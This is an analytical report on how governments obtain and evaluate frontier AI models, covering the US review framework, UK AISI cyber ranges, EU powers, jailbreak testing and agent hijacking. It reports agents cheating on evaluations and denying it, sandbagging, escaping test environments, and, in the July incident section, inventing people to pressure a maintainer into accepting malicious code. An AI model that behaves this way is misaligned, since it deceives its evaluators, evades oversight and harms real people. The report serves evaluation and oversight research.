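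**The classified benchmark.** Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to do well or badly on them. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't work out for itself whether its model is covered.

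**Designation by the NSA director.** The same clause leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA and others. On a strict reading, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but Rosen and O'Brien took it to mean the decision on which models pass the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats both decisions as the director's job. If the strict reading is right, the order doesn't name anyone to apply the threshold to a particular model.

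Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to find out whether a model in development counts as covered, to give the government access for up to 30 days, and to choose "trusted partners" jointly with the government. These partners would get the model early so that they can, for example, find and fix weaknesses in a power company's network before attackers have it too.

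The 30-day window comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The public may therefore have to wait considerably longer. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still be within the order's terms.

The window works poorly for a model its developer plans to use only internally, because it has no release date to count back from. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wanted the NSA to include such models explicitly. He pointed out that companies first use their most capable models internally, often long before release, and may keep some for their own AI research.

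The order also calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections while the government has a model. But under section 5, the order itself creates no legal right against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate agreement or another law to get compensation.

**The bar on mandatory licensing.** Section 3(c) prevents officials from using section 3 as authority to require a license, preclearance or permit. It does not limit their powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers within weeks. In mid-June the Commerce Department's export control agency ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to take them offline, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release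 of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, some of whom officials had to approve individually.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that people at the meeting weren't allowed to scan or photograph the document, so some of the companies have had to work from memory. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings, and some details may be wrong.

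An earlier Axios article from the day of the meeting, also titled *Scoop* (2026), gives the fullest account. It describes a framework for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Late submission makes the results more relevant to the public product but leaves a developer little time to retrain a model that does badly.

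Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would partly address the gap for internal use, but only for models that a company had decided to submit.

Nobody seems to have defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The lack of definitions is odd given the effort that went into a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. The reported definition instead covers national security risks in general and leaves out open-weight models, so an open-weight model could cross the threshold and still fall outside the review.

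That exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer can cut off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. Nolan also noted that the exclusion leaves out the models the US government worries about most, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American framework would probably not have brought those companies in. American developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

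Smaller companies have a more basic complaint because officials left most of them out of the discussions. Their larger competitors therefore know more about rules that may one day apply to everyone. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Companies that attended the discussions still had questions about how to start the process and who would see their models, and Axios' sources said the final version had no procedure for reporting incidents publicly.

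### What the lawsuit has revealed

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued four government bodies to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

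The government has disclosed little so far. In September it released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld another 30 records in full, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

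Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list of withheld records that the government had to supply. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could get access to a covered model before its release. The earliest message is from June 25, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

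The government withheld the messages because it had taken the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. If so, a hospital or utility with no existing contract might find it hard to get early access.

The government's claim that the framework is a national security secret is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and in August a White House official told Axios that officials had no duty to broadcast unclassified material. In October the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. It may have classified the framework since August, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early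 November.

### The UK and EU arrangements

UK AISI also needs developers' consent because it has no legal power to demand a model, but its access can still be extensive. Nolan reported that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with internet access on and important cyber filters off. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, which a test without internet access could not have shown.

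US government decisions could affect this access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the US framework, and the UK government did not respond to questions about it. If foreign governments can't be trusted partners, American developers might have to choose between following the framework and giving UK AISI a covered model before release.

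The European Commission has legal powers instead. The EU's AI Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The Next Web described the new powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under the Act, the Commission can use them in stages:

1. It can demand documents and other information from a provider.
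2. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through the provider's online interface or by other technical means, including to source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a large-scale risk.
3. It can tell the provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
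4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

The Commission may soon use these powers against leading American developers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

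The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't apply because the incidents happened during research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so this argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one already on sale in Europe. The exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that the incidents meet that description because the agents reached other companies' live systems. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that an accident during a closed test is not what the law means by real-world testing.

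If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over a model before its release, when US and UK evaluators may already be testing it. It could still act forcefully after release, but that might be too late for an open-weight model.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

The Trump administration's main argument for voluntary terms is that compulsory ones would slow American companies. In the order, Trump credits the industry's success partly to the government's refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with companies on security. There is some evidence that cooperation works. CAISI completed its first 40 or so evaluations without a law requiring them, and developers often gave it models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. If companies were compelled to give access, they might hand over only what the law required.

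The administration may also have had little choice but to make review voluntary. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He sees no obvious basis in existing national security laws for forcing developers to submit models. Congress could change that, and the Congressional Research Service lists federal testing requirements as an option for it to consider.

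The research service says voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. A legal requirement to take part would solve only the first problem, because a compulsory review could still use too narrow a definition or end too soon. The service also warns that if the government collected detailed information about models and cyber threats in one place, that information would become a target for attackers. This danger would exist whether review was voluntary or compulsory.

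It is also debatable how voluntary the US system is. The Next Web reports that companies can decline "without penalty", but Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told 高 that the system is "soft compliance" because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House believes its model threatens national security. The order to Anthropic in June supports her view. Officials can use export controls to stop a company from offering a model, even if they can't make the company submit it for testing. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to volunteer.

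This gives the United States some of the disadvantages of both approaches. Companies face pressure to comply but have no public rule to read, and the public can't check whether officials treat companies equally. Two critics with very different views on regulation both object to the secrecy. Nolan quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wanted to put the work in a civilian agency.

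The White House has continued to rely on promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The audits and controls could make the information that companies give evaluators more reliable, but they don't give the government a legal right to access a model.

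Congress or the White House could improve the system without making it compulsory. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists article, objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu suggests the Defense Department appoint assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

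Publishing the criteria would have few drawbacks and would help hospitals and utilities find out whether they qualify. The proposal for assessors is sound, but the centers, though independent of AI developers, work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to spot a technical error in the benchmark but would find it harder to tell the NSA publicly that it had set the wrong threshold.

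## Testing what a model can do

Once evaluators have access to a model, they have to find a way to measure a general worry, such as that the model might help criminals hack companies. They decide which specific harm to test for and choose tasks that represent it. Then they build a test environment, get the model to perform as well as it can, repeat the test, compare the results with those of earlier models or of people, and write up their findings. A poor choice at any step can make a dangerous model look harmless, or the reverse.

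On December 1, 2026, the UK's AISI announced that in its latest cyber test, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The models found ways in that nobody had planted, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute was open about the test's flaws.

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

What counts as success on a test depends on the harm in question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behavior. Each of these categories is too broad to test. A teenager who defaces a website and a foreign spy agency that steals a company's research are both cyber threats, but they call for different tests. UK AISI learns about real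 threats partly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the rest of the national security community.

The institute's Zero Energy test simulates a break-in at a well-defended company. The target is the IT network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

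In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for models to find. This makes a test easier to score, because the designers know every step and can see how far a model got. Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic, since a real company doesn't leave one on purpose. But a failure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance whether an attacker could get in at all.

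Ranges also take a long time to build, and this one took five months. Sets of short questions with automatic scoring are much quicker to use. UK AISI committed early to automated tests because it often had only a short time with a model before release, as one of its staff explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. But questions mainly measure knowledge, so a model could answer hundreds of them correctly and still be unable to complete a 30-step attack if the twelfth step goes wrong.

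### Getting the model to do its best

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out its abilities. They choose its instructions, its tools and how much computing power it may use. For Zero Energy, the UK institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had the models work without human help.

The limit on how much computing a model can use during a test is easy to overlook. In work published this summer, UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast AI seemed to be improving. Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by raising the limit and running the test again. If the success rate is still climbing, the limit held down the first score.

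The institute compared three OpenAI models, the oldest of which came out in July.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that some reporters compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the five months the institute had needed to build it. To compare the model with human attackers, the institute would instead have to give a skilled team the same network and starting point.

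The successes are stronger evidence than the failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, but a model that fails may still be capable of the task. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

Running the test was cheap compared with preparing it. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000. At the median time, they would take 185 hours one after another, but Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, so it must have run several attempts at once. The models beat the range the first time the institute used it, and the institute now needs a harder one. For tests like this, a shortage of good networks will probably limit a government before the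 cost of computing does.

### How many runs are enough

AI agents don't do the same thing every time, so one attempt shows very little. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because any higher success rate would give such a streak less than a 5% chance of happening.

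| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that fails a task in all ten test runs could still have a success rate of about one in four, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 95% of the time. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

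By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs mean that its success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its rate could be as high as 22%. These ranges are far enough apart to show that the newer model is better at this task.

Small samples are much less useful for comparing similar models. On The Last Ones, one of the UK institute's earlier ranges, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

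More runs can't make up for having only one network. Sixty runs on the Zero Energy network would give a precise success rate for that network only, and a mistake in its design would affect all 60. An evaluator who wants to know about companies in general should build more networks before running more attempts on the first. UK AISI has also released a tool that helps evaluators continue testing only where the result is still uncertain.

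### What the missing defenders and the setup error mean

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after someone noticed them, or do real damage to a live network.

This may be the most important gap, because avoiding detection seems to be one of the models' weaker skills. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives an average success rate of 100% on short network attack challenges, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An alert security team might therefore catch an attack that succeeded in the UK test. The team would have to act quickly, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra's best run lasted less than a working day.

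Because of the setup error, the models started with more access to the company's internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who has already infected an employee's laptop. The result is therefore good evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in, but weak evidence about getting in. The error was in the test itself, so repeating the runs could not correct it. In the next version, the institute plans to test starting outside the systems and starting inside them separately.

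The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This made the test harder by giving the models fewer ways in, but easier by giving them less to search through.

UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its top cyber risk rating, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI thought its test showed the second ability. The setup error weakens that conclusion somewhat, because an attack that starts inside the network skips the first stage.

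Results on "hardened" targets are also difficult to compare. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", while the UK institute reported 11 on a network it considered hardened. Both could be right if Irregular's targets were tougher, its runs were shorter, or the head start made the difference. A useful finding therefore describes the target's defenses instead of just calling it hardened. It should also give the model version, the state of the safeguards, the tools, the computing limit, the number of runs and any faults. The UK institute disclosed the faults, but few of them appeared in headlines.

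### Measuring how much a model helps a novice

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but a biological or chemical weapon still requires a person to do physical work. A model might outscore most scientists on an exam yet be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, can't recognize a wrong answer and ruins the samples. It might also help in ways that an exam misses, such as working out why an ordinary procedure failed. Evaluators therefore also run tests with human volunteers to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. UK AISI listed human uplift tests among its methods as early as February 2024, according to techUK (2024).

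In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless tasks. Both groups can search the internet, but only one can use the AI model. The difference between their success rates is the uplift. Without the internet-only group, the researchers would credit the model with information anyone could have looked up.

The research group Active Site ran one of the largest such trials in a real laboratory and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site registered its plan in advance. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of a virology lab's work. Four of the people with AI models (about 5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (about 6.6%).

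So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect on the main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (about 69% against 55%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the data, Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

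The results should reassure people about the models of mid-2025, but much less about those of December 2026. By the time a summer-long trial ends, developers will nearly always have replaced the models it tested. Such a trial also can't fit into the 30 days of access that the US executive order allows. Evaluators therefore have to rely mostly on faster tests for new models, but they can still use trials to learn how far a high score on those tests translates into help for a real person.

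### Old questions and easy tests

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. A model trained on them can get a high score by repeating memorized answers. Evaluators can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, the model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version built from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The model could have memorized some of the original flaws, which would explain part of the gap, but the newer flaws could also be harder. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by having human experts rate the difficulty of both sets.

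When every strong model scores 100%, a test also can't show which is best or how quickly they are improving. The UK institute now has this problem with Zero Energy, where both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and differ only in time and cost.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can also get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. In late 2025, CAISI researchers built an AI tool to search transcripts of past tests for this kind of cheating, then checked the successful cases themselves. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports how often agents had solved a task by cheating.

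| Test | What agents did | Share of test logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for published answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks, or wrote code that only worked for the test | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

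NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes a simple cheat in one of the CVE-Bench cases. The task was to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the automatic scoring system counted this as a success. That outcome might satisfy a real attacker, but it is poor evidence that the model can exploit the flaw.

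The percentages are low, and they are minimums because the tool may have missed some cases. But cheating was concentrated in certain tasks. At least three of the 15 tasks in CVE-Bench had loopholes that several models found. A model that used all three every time could add up to 20 percentage points to its score, enough to change a ranking. Failed attempts to cheat were also much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess an answer on at least one task.

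The UK institute also found cheating in July 2026. All five models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task to take a shortcut. The 14.1% figure isn't comparable with the American ones, which count only cheating that worked.

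AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes and giving models clear rules. Clear rules seem the least reliable of the three, because models in the UK tests broke explicit rules. UK AISI also has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It knows of no cheating that they missed, but it can't rule that out. Reviewing also takes time, which evaluators often lack before a release. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents.

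### When a model recognizes the test

It is hard to hide a test from the model being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

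If evaluators are testing ability, evaluation awareness is a problem mainly when the model fails. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't have pretended to break into Zero Energy, whether or not it recognized a simulation. But a model could avoid restrictions on its release by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can look for this by training the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score rises by more than the brief training could explain, it probably had the ability already. In December 2025, UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

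When evaluators test a model's behavior, its belief that it is being tested can mislead them. The model might follow the rules because it thinks it is being watched, or break them because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The second possibility arose in July 2026, when agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests attacked real people and the institute could not establish whether the agents had understood that their targets were real.

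### Keeping agents inside the test

In the test that went wrong, the institute compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in all. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour.

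In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

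The agents were still trying to complete the task the institute had set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the task's limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

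The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, must have included unauthorized actions. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions and accounts for others to use, and later agents found and used them. One in five is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would take unauthorized actions on its own. To measure a meaningful rate, evaluators have to isolate agents from one another as well as from the outside world.

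UK AISI points out that its agents did not escape from a sandbox, because it had given them internet access. The agents that hacked other systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic did escape, which was a more serious containment failure. One target appears to have been Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

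In another of UK AISI's cyber tests, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, but failed. In a separate exercise, UK AISI asked frontier models to look for weaknesses in its research platform. One of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data, using less than £150 of computing. The institute has fixed the flaw. Checks like this are cheap enough that other test centers could run them before every major evaluation.

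After the July incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. By the beginning of October, it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had also recreated the dangerous situation in simulation, where no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects without permission in 29.2% of these simulations, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

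Containment makes tests somewhat less realistic. The models in Zero Energy had no internet access, while a criminal's agent could download the latest tools, so the test may understate what the models can do. Blocking internet access also stops agents from looking up answers. It is the right default for models this capable, and evaluators whose tests need online tools could provide copies on a closed network.

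### Private questions and outside suppliers

NIST has used private test data for decades in its evaluations of speech and language technology, preparing unseen material for all participants and scoring them the same way. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench also includes private tasks. Agents still cheated most on that test, because keeping tasks private does not close a loophole in the scoring.

The best model scores only about 67% on DualChem, Scale AI's unpublished chemistry test, so the test can still distinguish between models and should be able to measure progress for some time. It tests knowledge, though, and can't show how much a model would help a novice. Officials would understand a score of 67% much better if they also knew how trained chemists and untrained people scored on the same questions.

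Keeping the questions secret prevents outside chemists from checking them for errors. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score only 95%, and nobody outside the project would know why. CAISSI could reduce this risk by having a few independent experts review the questions in confidence and by replacing some of the questions each year.

Outside suppliers have skills and staff that a small public institute may lack. Scale has experience writing large numbers of questions, and in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, UK AISI thanks the company for designing and building the ranges used in some of the institute's research. But suppliers also have their own interests. Meta, which competes with the other developers whose models Scale tests, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. A supplier that sells similar tests to developers might also reuse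 material, so a model could be trained on something close to the government's test. A contract can forbid this, but the government would need to inspect the supplier's records to know whether it had happened.

### UK guidance on risks during development

On October 12, 2026, the UK's AISI argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress in AI had outpaced several of the methods for managing risk and overseeing frontier models. It also argued that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

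The summer's incidents support testing models well before release. The agents that attacked outside systems did so during tests, in configurations unavailable to the public. An evaluation shortly before release would have come too late to prevent such an attack, however good its tasks and however often evaluators ran it. Developers would need to test a model's abilities before giving it tools and internet access inside the company, and again as training continued.

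The institute wants to develop these practices with companies and other technical bodies, including CAISSI, and hopes they will later inform formal standards. It says it isn't trying to impose requirements. That is realistic for a body that depends on developers' consent, but it leaves each company to decide when a partly trained model is capable enough to test.

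## Testing safeguards, AI agents and foreign models

UK AISI ran its Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards off. Evaluators also run tests with safeguards on, to measure how much effort a criminal would need to get the same help from the product on sale. That effort can be high for a very capable model and almost zero for a weak one.

Successes and failures also mean something different in a safeguard test than in a capability test. One successful attack proves that the safeguard has a weakness, but a week of failed attacks shows only that those attackers did not defeat it in that time.

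### How governments test refusals and filters

Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, use separate monitoring models to block dangerous questions or answers, and ban users who repeatedly make such requests. Government testers pose as attackers. They collect requests that break the developer's rules and look for a jailbreak, a way to make the model answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

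The testers record how many requests the model answers, how much useful detail the answers contain and how long the attack took to develop. They need all three because a model can appear to comply and still give a vague or wrong answer.

In UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, the institute proposed five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
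2. List the safeguards, including any that keep dangerous users out altogether.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing it or checking it.
4. Plan regular retests, since people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step, stating whom the safeguard is meant to stop, is easy to skip, but without it nobody can say whether a result is a pass or a fail. For example, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may be enough to stop a bored teenager but far too little to stop a terrorist group with a trained chemist. UK AISI's later paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example of the whole argument.

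### How much effort an attack takes

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. But jailbreaks have sometimes become much harder to find. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first system, but more than seven hours and a new attack to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as much effort.

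That comparison covers only two unnamed systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it isn't an industry average. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) used the institute's work to show how uneven protection is, giving times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had evidently put their effort where they feared the worst harm. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

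Expert hours are a useful but imperfect measure. A novice would probably need much longer than seven hours to find the same jailbreak, but could copy it from a website in almost no time. The protection therefore also depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Automation could make the measure obsolete, because an attacker might then need computing power more than skill. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

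*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That amount would deter a casual user, but probably not a criminal gang that expects to make more than that from attacking one company.

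FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks better than the UK government's. Penligent, a security company, relays OpenAI's account that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and added defenses against them before release, which may explain part of the difference. UK AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks with more testing.

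OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI has collected, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would handle new attacks designed for it. CAISI's work on AI agents shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of attack.

### Agents that obey hidden instructions

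A person who jailbreaks a model is trying to misuse it, whereas in agent hijacking the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize their email, and one message contains a stranger's instruction to forward private files. An agent receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as a single input, and it may fail to tell them apart.

To measure agent hijacking, evaluators build a simulated office with fake email, files and calendars. They give the agent an ordinary job and plant a malicious instruction in something it has to read. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The evaluators can count successes across many combinations of ordinary jobs and malicious instructions.

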